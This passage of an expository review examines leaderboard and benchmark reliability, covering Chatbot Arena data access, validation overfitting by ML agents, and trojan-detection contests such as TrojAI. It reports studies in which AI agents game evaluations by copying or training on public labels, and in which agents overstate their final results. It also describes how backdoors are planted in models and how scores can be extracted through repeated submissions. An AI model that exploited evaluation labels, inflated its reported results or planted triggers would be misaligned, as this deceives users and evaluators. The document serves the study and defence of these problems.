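The operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, dispute much of this. According to The Decoder, they said the study contained factual errors and denied that submitting several variants automatically gives a company an advantage. They were considering some of the study's recommendations, including fairer rules for choosing which models to show.

Chatbot Arena's operators say their policy of listing only the released model's score stops companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing". Willison, who writes a blog on language models, quotes this statement and objects that companies can still cherry-pick by testing dozens of models, releasing the one that scored highest and leaving the others' scores unpublished.

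Both points have some merit. Publishing a score only for the released model can remove the luck, if the score is based mainly on new votes. But it doesn't address unequal opportunities to find a variant that Arena voters like.

### Training on Arena prompts

Private testing also gives a company more data. A company that serves its model through its own interface receives every prompt visitors send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On its busiest day, the most heavily sampled model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

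LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. This is a reasonable way to run a chat service, but because the largest laboratories often have several of the best models, it also gives them more data they can use to stay ahead.

The data are useful because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much a developer could gain from the data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the final stage of training. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

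| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the Arena. It differs from adaptive overfitting, because a model trained this way should also do better on new Arena prompts. The concern is a distribution gap, meaning that Arena prompts may not represent what other users want. MMLU is a poor test of this gap, since a model can become much better at conversation without learning more facts. A fairer test would use prompts from a different group of users.

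The mix of prompts also changes, which makes the scores less reliable when the operators retire models. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps a score based on older prompts, and its past results continue to affect other models' scores. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving votes, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the tasks changed, altered the ranking of the other three.

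### AI agents that choose their own entry

MLE-bench is a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions for AI agents. An agent writes programs that train models, scores them on validation data, and submits the one that scores best. The benchmark awards the submission a medal if it would have earned one on the human leaderboard.

A researcher who has the hidden test scores can check whether the agent chose its best model. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report in *AIRA2* that Toledo and colleagues did this in 2025. Choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

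Not all of this difference is overfitting. Suppose an agent builds ten equally good models, and chance gives each test score a standard deviation of one point. The highest test score will average 1.5 points above the models' expected score. A model chosen on separate validation data will not have this advantage on the test set, so the gap will average 1.5 points even though the agent has not overfitted and had no better model to choose.

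Huang and Xiao (*Compiled Agency*, 2026) measured how much of such a gap can come from luck. Their agents wrote programs that play computer games, and the researchers saved every version. For one game, they tested the versions on 80 hidden starting positions. When they picked the best version on the same positions used to score it, it beat the agent's final version by a median of 0.05 on their scale. When they picked it on half the positions and scored it on the other half, the gain fell to 0.01. Much of the original gap was probably luck, though perhaps not the full four-fifths, because 40 positions are a weaker basis for choosing than 80.

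By the split-half method, 36 of 100 sessions left a clearly better version behind, with a gain of at least 0.02. The agents overstated their final results in 18 of the 21 cases where they made a claim that Huang and Xiao could check. In 65 of the 91 sessions of this game that the agents ended themselves, they never tested the final program on a new starting position.

Giving agents fresh validation data partway through the work improved the programs themselves. Refreshing the validation positions raised success on the hidden test in all nine completed pairs of sessions, by an average of 12.4 points. Three other pairs did not finish. An agent that keeps testing on the same few cases can miss faults that new cases would reveal.

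#### Noise or overfitting?

Earlier agents had often become worse on the hidden test as they continued to search, which researchers attributed to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed AIRA2 partly to test that explanation. In AIRA2, eight agents work in parallel to improve a shared collection of candidate programs. The system evaluates the candidates as follows:

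1. It divides the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice.
2. The agents see the labels of the training part only.
3. A separate process scores each candidate on the search part and tells the agents only the score.
4. When the search ends, the system submits the candidate that did best on the last 10%, which had no influence on the search.

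For comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also let the agents divide the data themselves and report their own validation scores, as earlier systems had done. They ran both versions on 30 MLE-bench competitions. With self-reported scores, the agents' average percentile among human entrants was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours, compared with 71.8 and 76.0 under the new procedure. These averages imply gains of 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

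Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised the validation data. Their main evidence is that test performance rose throughout the three days even when they chose the final entry on the search part, which the agents had been trying to do well on. The result was nearly as good as choosing on the untouched 10%. If the agents had badly overfitted the search part, choosing on it should have given worse results over time.

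A fixed validation set helps when comparing candidates because all of them are tested on the same easy and hard items, as in Yadav and Bottou's comparisons of digit classifiers. An agent that draws new validation data for each candidate is more likely to keep a model just because its items were easy.

The new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents all at once, so the comparison doesn't show that noise was the only problem. Separate experiments would be needed to measure how much each change contributed. Besides noise, Hambardzumyan and colleagues had seen faulty evaluation code that gave a candidate a perfect score whatever data it used, which can ruin the rest of a search. They also warn that real overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

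A gap of about four percentile points remained between AIRA2's chosen entry and the entry with the highest test score. Some of that gap is due to luck in the highest score, so the room for improvement is smaller than the gap.

#### One long session or several

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the same kind of gap for different ways of organising an agent's work. When an agent started afresh for each attempt and submitted the one with the best validation score, that attempt fell 6.8 percentile points short of the one with the best test score. When the agent worked in one continuous 24-hour session, the gap was 1.9 points. They suggest that a continuous session reuses the same validation code, so its scores are easier to compare, which agrees with the AIRA2 result.

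Running several sessions in parallel made the choice harder. The next table gives average percentiles on 14 competitions.

| Arrangement | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| One session with helper agents | 63.6 | 67.4 | 3.8 |
| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

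The three sessions that exchanged messages produced good models but often submitted a worse one, possibly because they compared validation scores from different data. Their medal rate was 33.3% when the agents chose which model to submit, and choosing by test score would have raised it to 53.0%. The 95% intervals around the average percentiles in the table extend about 2 to 5 points on each side, so the smaller differences between arrangements may be due to chance.

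Choosing among several attempts can still improve results. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, running each of six combinations of agent and language model 52 times. They scored every result on a million hidden flights. Picking the best of three valid attempts on a separate evaluation set of 100,000 flights raised the median AUC on the hidden flights by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt. The evaluation set was large enough that the winner's lead mostly reflected better performance rather than chance.

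However, the evaluation set and the hidden flights both came from 2006. On flights from 2007, the agents' programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code. A fresh sample from 2006 could not have revealed this drop, because it came from a change in the data distribution between the two years.

### The compression experiment

To test the description-length explanation, Bertran, Roth and Wu checked whether short summaries were enough to repeat an agent's results on eight datasets. The tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples.

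The experiment used three agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus:

1. The explorer trained models, saw the exact validation score of each, and used it to decide what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Each time the explorer set a new record, the compressor summarised its method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
3. The reproducer received the summary, the training data and some basic code, and trained a model from scratch. It had no access to the validation data or the explorer's code.

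Because the reproducer was a new agent, it remembered nothing of the explorer's search.

With 32-token summaries, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 records. The few failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out necessary details. With no summary, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. For the small language model, the explorer had made about 30 changes to the standard settings, and a 16-token summary was enough to repeat the result. At eight tokens, performance dropped sharply because the summary no longer had room for settings such as the batch size.

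These results are stronger evidence against large inflation than against small inflation. Bertran and colleagues counted a reproduction as a match if its score was within 5% of the explorer's in relative terms, so a reproducer could score 89.3% against the explorer's 94% and still match. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned CIFAR-10 models on test data, they found inflation of less than 0.2 points, which is far too small for this test to detect.

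The description-length guarantee is loose here too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is about 20 points. The guarantee also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. A separate holdout that none of the agents saw gives more direct evidence. The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets, even though it had access to exact scores.

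#### Feedback of one bit

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each model beat its previous best. This rule is stricter than the original Ladder, which publishes a rounded score after each clear improvement. On all eight datasets, the explorer did as well on the holdout as it had with exact scores, or slightly better, so exact scores seem to have given it little extra help.

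One-bit replies also make it possible to calculate a useful error margin. Suppose the explorer may submit T models. The first one always counts as an improvement. By the time of the j-th improvement, the replies are fully determined by which of the later submissions were the other j − 1 improvements. There are at most

N = C(T − 1, j − 1)

possibilities, where C counts the ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1. The error margin is then the same as for N models fixed in advance.

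Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements, and divided a 5% failure probability equally among the seven. For the seventh improvement, N is about 14 million. With 5,000 examples, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 examples, it would grow from 17 points to 33.

A tighter calculation for accuracy scores reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. Validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, and the differences fell within the margins. In some cases the interval for a later model lay entirely above that for an earlier one, which shows the explorer had made real progress. The guarantee holds only if the host fixes the number of submissions and improvements in advance.

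The language model may have seen some of the public validation data during its original training, and such contamination would bypass both restrictions. Bertran and colleagues think this had little effect, because the explorer improved slowly and very short summaries failed. They acknowledge that only datasets newer than the model could settle the question.

#### When agents can see the validation data

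Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorer to maximise its validation score "at all costs" and gave it the validation examples themselves. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, to increase the advantage of memorising.

The explorer now trained on validation examples or mixed them into its training data. At 38 of 102 records, its validation result was more than 10% better than its holdout result. A reproducer with a 128-token summary did not recover this advantage, and its performance followed the explorer's holdout score. Since the instructions, the access and the data all changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most.

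A failure to reproduce could serve as a test for cheating. It flagged all 38 inflated records and 6 of the other 64, a false-alarm rate of 9%. Where cheating is rare, most flagged entries would be false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 entries were inflated, the test would flag those 10 and about 93 others. A host could use it to decide which entries to examine, but not to disqualify anyone.

### Using the answers instead of the scores

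A large gap between public and private scores can arise because an agent overfitted through repeated feedback or because it trained on the validation labels, which requires access to the file of answers but no scores. Researchers who report such a gap should say which happened, because the remedies differ. Limits on submissions and less precise scores reduce what an entrant can learn from feedback, but they have no effect on an agent that can read the labels.

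*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in this position. It defines public score exploitation as using the public labels as a shortcut to a better public score, without improving results on private data. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to predict incomes from census data. Each agent had 600 training examples and a public evaluation file with 200 labeled examples. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one.

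GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each exploited the labels in all five of their runs. Public accuracy reached 100% every time, while accuracy on 200 private examples averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 first used the labels after an average of 1.4 rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 3.6. An attacker who saw only scores would need about 1,700 submissions to reach 99% accuracy on 200 yes-or-no labels using the boosting attack.

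Chen and colleagues then ran 13 agents three times on each of 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle, for up to 30 rounds. They found exploitation in 403 of the 1,326 runs and at least once in every task. Among the rounds with exploitation:

- 52.6% copied the public labels into the predictions.
- 47.0% trained a model on them.
- 9.6% used them to tune a model's settings.
- 14.4% used some other shortcut.

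Some rounds fell into more than one group. The boundary is less clear in the last two groups. Validation sets exist for tuning settings on labelled data outside the training set, so a user who wants to forbid such tuning has to say so. Copying labels, by contrast, cannot help anyone predict new cases.

OpenAI's models exploited the labels in 61.0% of runs, mostly by copying them. Anthropic's did so in 27.3%, mostly by training on them, which left a smaller gap between public and private scores. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely did either. Across the 13 agents, those with better private results exploited the labels more often, with a rank correlation of up to 0.77. The correlation may partly reflect differences between companies, since the agents came from only four model families.

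The language model GPT-5.4 classified which rounds counted as exploitation, after a smaller model had screened them all. Chen and colleagues checked a sample against human judgements and found good agreement. The total of 403 could be too low, because it excludes any exploitation that the smaller model missed.

In a separate comparison, more pressure from the user made exploitation start sooner, after an average of 4.1 rounds rather than 19.7. An explicit instruction not to exploit the labels cut the share of runs with exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a host who keeps the labels out of the agent's reach does not have to rely on the agent to obey it.

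Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found fewer violations without such pressure. Their agents worked alone, under written rules that gave each data file a purpose. In 10 of 312 runs, the final program either trained on the labelled evaluation file or calculated features from the whole batch of flights it had to predict. Those 10 runs included the seven highest-scoring ones, and excluding them lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770.

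Those scores came from the hidden flights, which no agent had seen. The evaluation file, which agents were forbidden to train on, covered the same year as the hidden flights, while the official training data came from the year before. Training on the evaluation file therefore gave an agent more relevant data and really improved its predictions for that year. Comparing public and private scores could have missed these violations. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found them by tracing how each program used the labels and the data it had to predict.

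## Small hidden test sets: trojan-detection contests and ARC Prize

Agents cannot copy labels that never leave the host's computers. TrojAI, a US government programme on finding trojans in AI models, took this precaution further than most contests by having entrants submit a program, which the hosts ran on hidden data. Chance was a bigger problem than copying, because most TrojAI test sets had fewer than 300 items. Other trojan-detection contests also have small test sets, as does ARC Prize, a reasoning contest whose organisers used one set of 100 hidden tasks for years.

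### A trained model as a test item

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019, and the standards agency NIST ran the evaluations. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 datasets, one for each round of the contest.

In most TrojAI rounds, each test item is a whole trained model, rather than a picture as in an image contest. The entrant's detector has to report the probability that the model contains a trojan, and about half of the models do. To plant a trojan, an attacker might, for example, poison the training data of an intrusion-detection model so that it ignores any traffic with a certain pattern. The model works normally on all other traffic, so ordinary tests don't reveal the trojan. TrojAI imitates the position of a buyer who receives a finished model from a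 supplier, without the training data, and has to decide whether to trust it.

The hosts have to train another model, and train it well, for each test item they add. Entrants' detectors often raised false alarms on models that made many mistakes, so the hosts aimed for high accuracy. They also tried to make the models robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a trained model and can look much like triggers. The hosts made 19,264 models for the 27 datasets, the largest with nine billion parameters. Another 28,235 were left over, either as spares or because they did not meet the accuracy criteria.

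Some labels are disputable. A model that nobody has tampered with can learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. A detector that flags such a model loses points even though it has found a real fault. In a test set of 48 models, each disputed label changes accuracy by about two percentage points.

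### Sealed execution and two hidden sets

TrojAI teams received labelled training models for each round. To enter, they went through the following steps:

1. The team packaged its detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs.
2. If the team wanted to check for bugs, the hosts first ran the container on a few public training models.
3. The hosts ran it on the hidden test models, inside a virtual machine with no network access.
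4. The hosts published the score on a leaderboard and sent the team any relevant logs and plots.

The hosts could have sent out the test models without labels and collected the teams' answers, as Kaggle's older contests did with test items. They decided against it because they wanted an automatic detector, and people might have inspected the models by hand. Logs from a sealed run can reveal more than a score does, so a host who returns them has to control what they contain.

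Teams had to wait between submissions. The hosts set this limit to avoid overloading the computers, but it also slows how quickly teams can learn about the test set from their scores. Most rounds had a second hidden set, which TrojAI calls the holdout. During a round, the hosts ran every detector on the test set but only the best ones on the holdout, so the test set worked like a public leaderboard and the holdout like a private one.

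Sealed execution does not stop the boosting attack. A container can calculate a fingerprint from each model's weights and use it to pick a random but repeatable answer. If every answer is a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, the entrant can work out from the log loss exactly how many answers are on the right side of 0.5. Combining 100 such submissions by majority vote would give about 75% accuracy on a test set of 144 models and 50% on the holdout. TrojAI's contractors had little reason to try this, since each team had to register a contact at its institution, but an open contest with a large prize would need the holdout.

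| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | None |
| Language models (instruction-tuned), October 2024 | 11 | 136 | None |
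| Removing trojans from language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | None |
| Language models (pre-trained), April 2024 | 12 | 12 | None |

The median round had 144 test models. Five rounds had no holdout, including all three on large language models, which are the most expensive to make. In those five rounds, the only hidden-test scores come from models that were also used to give teams feedback.

### How precise is an AUC from 48 models?

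Many TrojAI rounds ranked detectors by AUC. Suppose a test set has m trojaned and m clean models. The measured AUC is the share of the m² pairs of one trojaned and one clean model that the detector ranks correctly. A set of 48 models has 576 pairs, but each model appears in 24 of them, so one unusual model changes many pairs at once. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUC, takes this into account:

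SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / m².

Here A is the expected AUC. Q₁ is the probability that two random trojaned models both rank above one random clean model, and Q₂ is the probability that one random trojaned model ranks above two random clean ones. The formula approximates Q₁ as A/(2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A² is 0.0508. With 24 models of each kind, SE² is (0.09 + 23 × 0.0508)/576, or 0.0022, so the standard error is 0.047. With 252 of each kind, the standard error is 0.014.

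A leaderboard compares detectors on the same models, which makes the estimated difference between two AUCs more precise if both detectors tend to do badly on the same models. If each AUC has standard error SE and their sampling errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). The last three columns of the table show how large a lead has to be, at this level of AUC, to exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference.

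| Test models | Standard error at AUC 0.90 | 95% range | Lead needed, r = 0 | Lead needed, r = 0.5 | Lead needed, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.098 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 48 | 0.047 | 0.81–0.99 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 144 | 0.027 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 288 | 0.019 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 504 | 0.014 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With 48 models, a detector at 0.90 is clearly better than guessing, but one at 0.85 could easily be just as good. With 504 models, a lead of 0.05 is convincing but a lead of 0.01 is not. The figures for 12 models are rough because six models of each kind are too few for a normal approximation. These thresholds apply to two detectors chosen in advance. The top entry on a long leaderboard needs a larger margin because its rank is partly due to luck.

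### Did the TrojAI teams overfit?

Reese and colleagues examined two easily confused problems, overfitting and over-specialisation. A detector is overfitted if it has memorised the data it has seen instead of learning general signs of a trojan. It is over-specialised if its developers tuned it to one round's kind of model at the expense of other kinds.

They tested for overfitting in round 4, the image-classification round of February 2021. They ran the teams' detectors on the round's training, test and holdout models and compared the cross-entropy (log loss). Lower values are better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69.

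A detector that has memorised the training models will do much better on them than on either hidden set. Leaderboard overfitting is only the gap between the two hidden sets, which appears when a team extracts information about the test set through repeated submissions and its detector does better there than on the holdout.

Reese and colleagues plotted the results for three teams:

- **Perspecta-PurdueRutgers** started with a poor detector. Its next three did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones, well enough to pass the threshold for beating the round. Later entries improved slightly, apart from one probable bug, until the last three became much worse, perhaps because the team was trying new techniques.
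- **TrinitySRITrojAI** began at about the level of guessing and gradually improved on both hidden sets. Its last entry improved on them again while getting worse on the training models.
- **TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU** submitted many detectors, none of which came close to beating the round.

The teams often overfitted their detectors to the training models, but none did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout. Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams were not using information from their test runs to tune their detectors.

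This agrees with the Kaggle results, but the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Reese and colleagues judged the gap from graphs of the average loss and its standard deviation. With 288 models in each hidden set, the difference between a detector's two AUCs has a standard error of about 0.027 when the AUCs are near 0.90. A single detector could therefore gain 0.05 from adaptation, and the gain would be hard to distinguish from chance. Successive entries from one team share much of their method, so a long series of them provides less evidence than the number of entries suggests.

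Round 4 also had one of the larger test sets. The same number of submissions could cause more overfitting in a round with 48 test models, where Reese and colleagues did not repeat the analysis. Five rounds had no holdout, so making this comparison for them would require training more models.

### The same detectors on other rounds

To test for over-specialisation, Reese and colleagues ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds. These were all image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. A wider comparison was not possible because a detector for images cannot run on language models.

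| Team | Submitted to | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 2 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 2 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| ARM-UCSD | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 3 | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 3 | Good for several entries | Good | Poor |
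| TrinitySRITrojAI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Round 4 | Good for some entries | Fair for some entries | Good |

Detectors that did well on their own round usually did much worse on the others, even though the task and the type of data were the same. A holdout from the same round cannot reveal this over-specialisation, because the gap comes from differences in distribution between rounds.

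Reese and colleagues point out that Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's detectors worked on more rounds over time, which they count as a success for the programme. But by round 4 the team had access to the public training models from rounds 2 and 3, so a good result on those rounds does not show that its detectors could handle an unfamiliar kind of model. Testing detectors on rounds after the one they were built for is stricter, and no detector did well on that test. Round 2 detectors had slight success at best on rounds 3 and 4, and none of the strong round 3 detectors worked well on round 4.

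### Linear classifiers that look only at weights

Most TrojAI teams adapted their methods to each round. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used one simple method across several rounds. It never runs the suspect model and treats the model's weights as a list of numbers:

1. Where all the models started from the same pre-trained model, subtract that model's weights. Then rescale each layer.
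2. Find the 1,000 weights whose values best separate the clean training models from the trojaned ones.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of those weights by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

The second step would find an apparent signal even in pure noise. With 48 clean and 48 trojaned training models and 10 million uninformative weights, about 1,000 weights would by chance separate the two groups with an AUC above 0.73 or below 0.27, so the hidden test sets were essential.

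The next table combines Huster and colleagues' leaderboard results with the test set sizes from Reese and colleagues.

| Round | Task | Test models | Linear classifier (AUC) | Best rival (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 216 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 185 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
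| 15 | Question answering | 240 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 296 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The test sets are large enough to show that the rival was better in rounds 13 and 16. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the classifier's lead in round 11 is about two standard errors and the rival's lead in round 15 is about one and a half. Both leads would be clearer if the detectors tended to fail on the same models. It matters more that such a simple method came close to 1.0 in four rounds.

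#### A common starting point

One possible reason is how the hosts made the models. In the image and language rounds, they fine-tuned standard pre-trained models, so a given weight had roughly the same role in every model of the same design, which made the weights easy to compare.

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, did not provide this help. Its organisers trained every model from random starting weights and designed the trojans to evade detection. When two networks start from different random weights, the seventh unit in one may do the same job as the two-hundredth unit in the other. Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by value before comparing models.

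| Data | Model | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Huster and colleagues computed these scores by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the 250 training models for each task and averaging the results. They did not use the contest's hidden test set because its labels are not public.

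Without sorting, the classifier did little better than guessing on two of the four tasks, so a common starting point clearly helps. It is not essential, though, because the unsorted classifier still scored 1.00 and 0.89 on the reinforcement learning models in rounds 14 and 16, which also started from random weights. Sorting also made a linear method work on trojans that the 2022 organisers had tried to hide.

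The evidence on how much sorting hurts detection in fine-tuned models is mixed. When Huster and colleagues broke down round 11 by model type, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one type and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. But the sorted version scored 0.99 on that round's leaderboard.

#### A common production line

In nearly all these tests, the same hosts made the training and test models by the same procedure. A classifier trained on labelled examples of trojaned and clean models can learn any consistent difference between them, whether or not the trojan causes it. Huster and colleagues could not fully explain what their classifier was using. They expected trojaned models to have larger weights, because a small trigger has to cause a strong reaction, but the overall size of the weights was about the same in both groups. A classifier given only the size of each layer's weights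 was still right 64% of the time.

Round 13 removed some of this consistency by using test models with a different distribution and different triggers from the training models. The linear classifier's score fell to 0.52. The best rival scored 0.93 with a form of trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. This method relies less on resemblance to known examples.

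Huster and colleagues found some evidence on the other side in an experiment on 400 small models trained to recognise pictures of clothing. They trained the sorted classifier on models with one kind of trigger and tested it on models with another. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0, so the classifier had not simply learned one trigger. But the same team had trained all 400 models, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier would work on models trained by another team.

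The high scores are therefore good evidence that the detectors would work on new models from the same hosts. But a buyer who suspects a supplier of planting trojans doesn't have a labelled set of that supplier's clean and trojaned models to learn from.

### The 2023 challenge: one model with 1,000 trojans

The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge put 1,000 trojans into a single language model. Each of 100 harmful outputs had ten triggers, texts that made the model produce it. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The challenge held separate contests for models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

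The score was the average of two measures. One, recall, compared an entrant's triggers with the planted ones by counting shared words and phrases. The other, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured whether the entrant's triggers produced the harmful output.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 on attack success but only 0.167 on recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because they share some phrases with the planted triggers by chance. Entrants had found many texts that produced the harmful outputs, but most were not the ones the organisers had planted.

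Most entrants scored close to 1.0 on attack success, so the order at the top depended on recall, and the best recall was no better than chance. More test items would not have fixed this. The 800 hidden triggers were also all in one model, so a score is weak evidence of how well a method would work on another model.

The team that Maloyan and colleagues describe also adapted its answers to the scoring rule. Entrants could submit 20 triggers for each output, and recall depended on the closest match to each planted trigger. The team dropped triggers that were too similar to each other, since a more varied list has more chances of an accidental match. This tactic is not leaderboard overfitting, because the team needed no feedback from hidden data to use it, and the same trick would also work on a fresh test set.

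The organisers released new models for the final phase and tried to plant the triggers more firmly in them, with partial success. In the earlier models, a search that started from a planted trigger could easily find a text that worked better. During the final phase, one team found that a known trigger for one output was a good starting point in the search for a trigger for another, even when the two texts had nothing in common. This may be a side effect of planting so many trojans in one model. Maloyan and colleagues suspect that the organisers made the trojans easier to find than a determined attacker would.

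### The European Space Agency's contest

In 2025, the European Space Agency ran a trojan contest on Kaggle called Trojan Horse Hunt. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which used 45 models that forecast readings from a spacecraft. The organisers planted one trigger in every model except one, which they left clean to catch false alarms. A trigger is a short pattern in three channels of data, and when it appears in a model's input, the model repeats it in its forecast. Entrants had to reconstruct the patterns.

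The public leaderboard used 15 triggers and the private one used the other 30. Teams could submit three times a day and choose two entries for the final ranking. The daily limit allowed each team about 280 submissions over three months, but the 217 teams made only 1,520 in total, an average of seven each.

The error ranges from 0, for a perfect reconstruction, to 1. On the private triggers, the winner scored 0.044, and the next four teams scored 0.051, 0.057, 0.067 and 0.080. An entry of all zeros scored 0.173, and only half of the teams beat it.

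Kotowski and colleagues give private scores for the top 14 teams but no public ones, so the usual comparison between the two isn't possible. They also list the lowest error that any submission achieved on each trigger. These errors average 0.011 for the 15 public triggers and 0.016 for the 30 private ones. The difference could come from tuning to the public leaderboard, from slightly easier public triggers, or, at about 1.6 standard errors, from chance.

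#### How certain is the ranking?

Kotowski and colleagues call the order of the top five "indisputable" because the differences between them are statistically significant. Their test treats the 30 private triggers as 6,750 separate data points, one for each of 75 time steps in three channels. But the points within a trigger are not independent, because a team that gets a trigger's shape wrong gets many of its 225 points wrong together. The effective sample size is closer to 30, so the test overstates how certain the order is.

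The winner's lead of 0.007 over second place equals an error of 0.21 on one of the 30 triggers. The second team had trouble with a rapidly oscillating trigger, and the third missed one trigger entirely. A different selection of 30 triggers could have changed the order of the best teams, but their lead over the all-zero entry is much too large to have been reversed that way.

#### Guessing how the organisers chose triggers

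TrojAI kept its test models sealed, but entrants in this contest could download all 45 models and study them as long as they liked. The winner assumed that people had designed the triggers and would have picked simple shapes. The winner's search started from 35 candidates, such as lines, steps and waves, with sizes taken from an example in the contest's documentation. The program took more than 13 hours to run. The second team's method did not converge on a pattern for the clean model, so the team entered zeros by hand.

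Both choices were within the rules and gave correct answers on the private triggers. They may not help against an attacker who picks an unusual pattern, and nobody could correct an automatic detector by hand for each model. A private leaderboard does not penalise such assumptions, because the same organisers designed the public and private triggers.

### ARC Prize and its 100 private tasks

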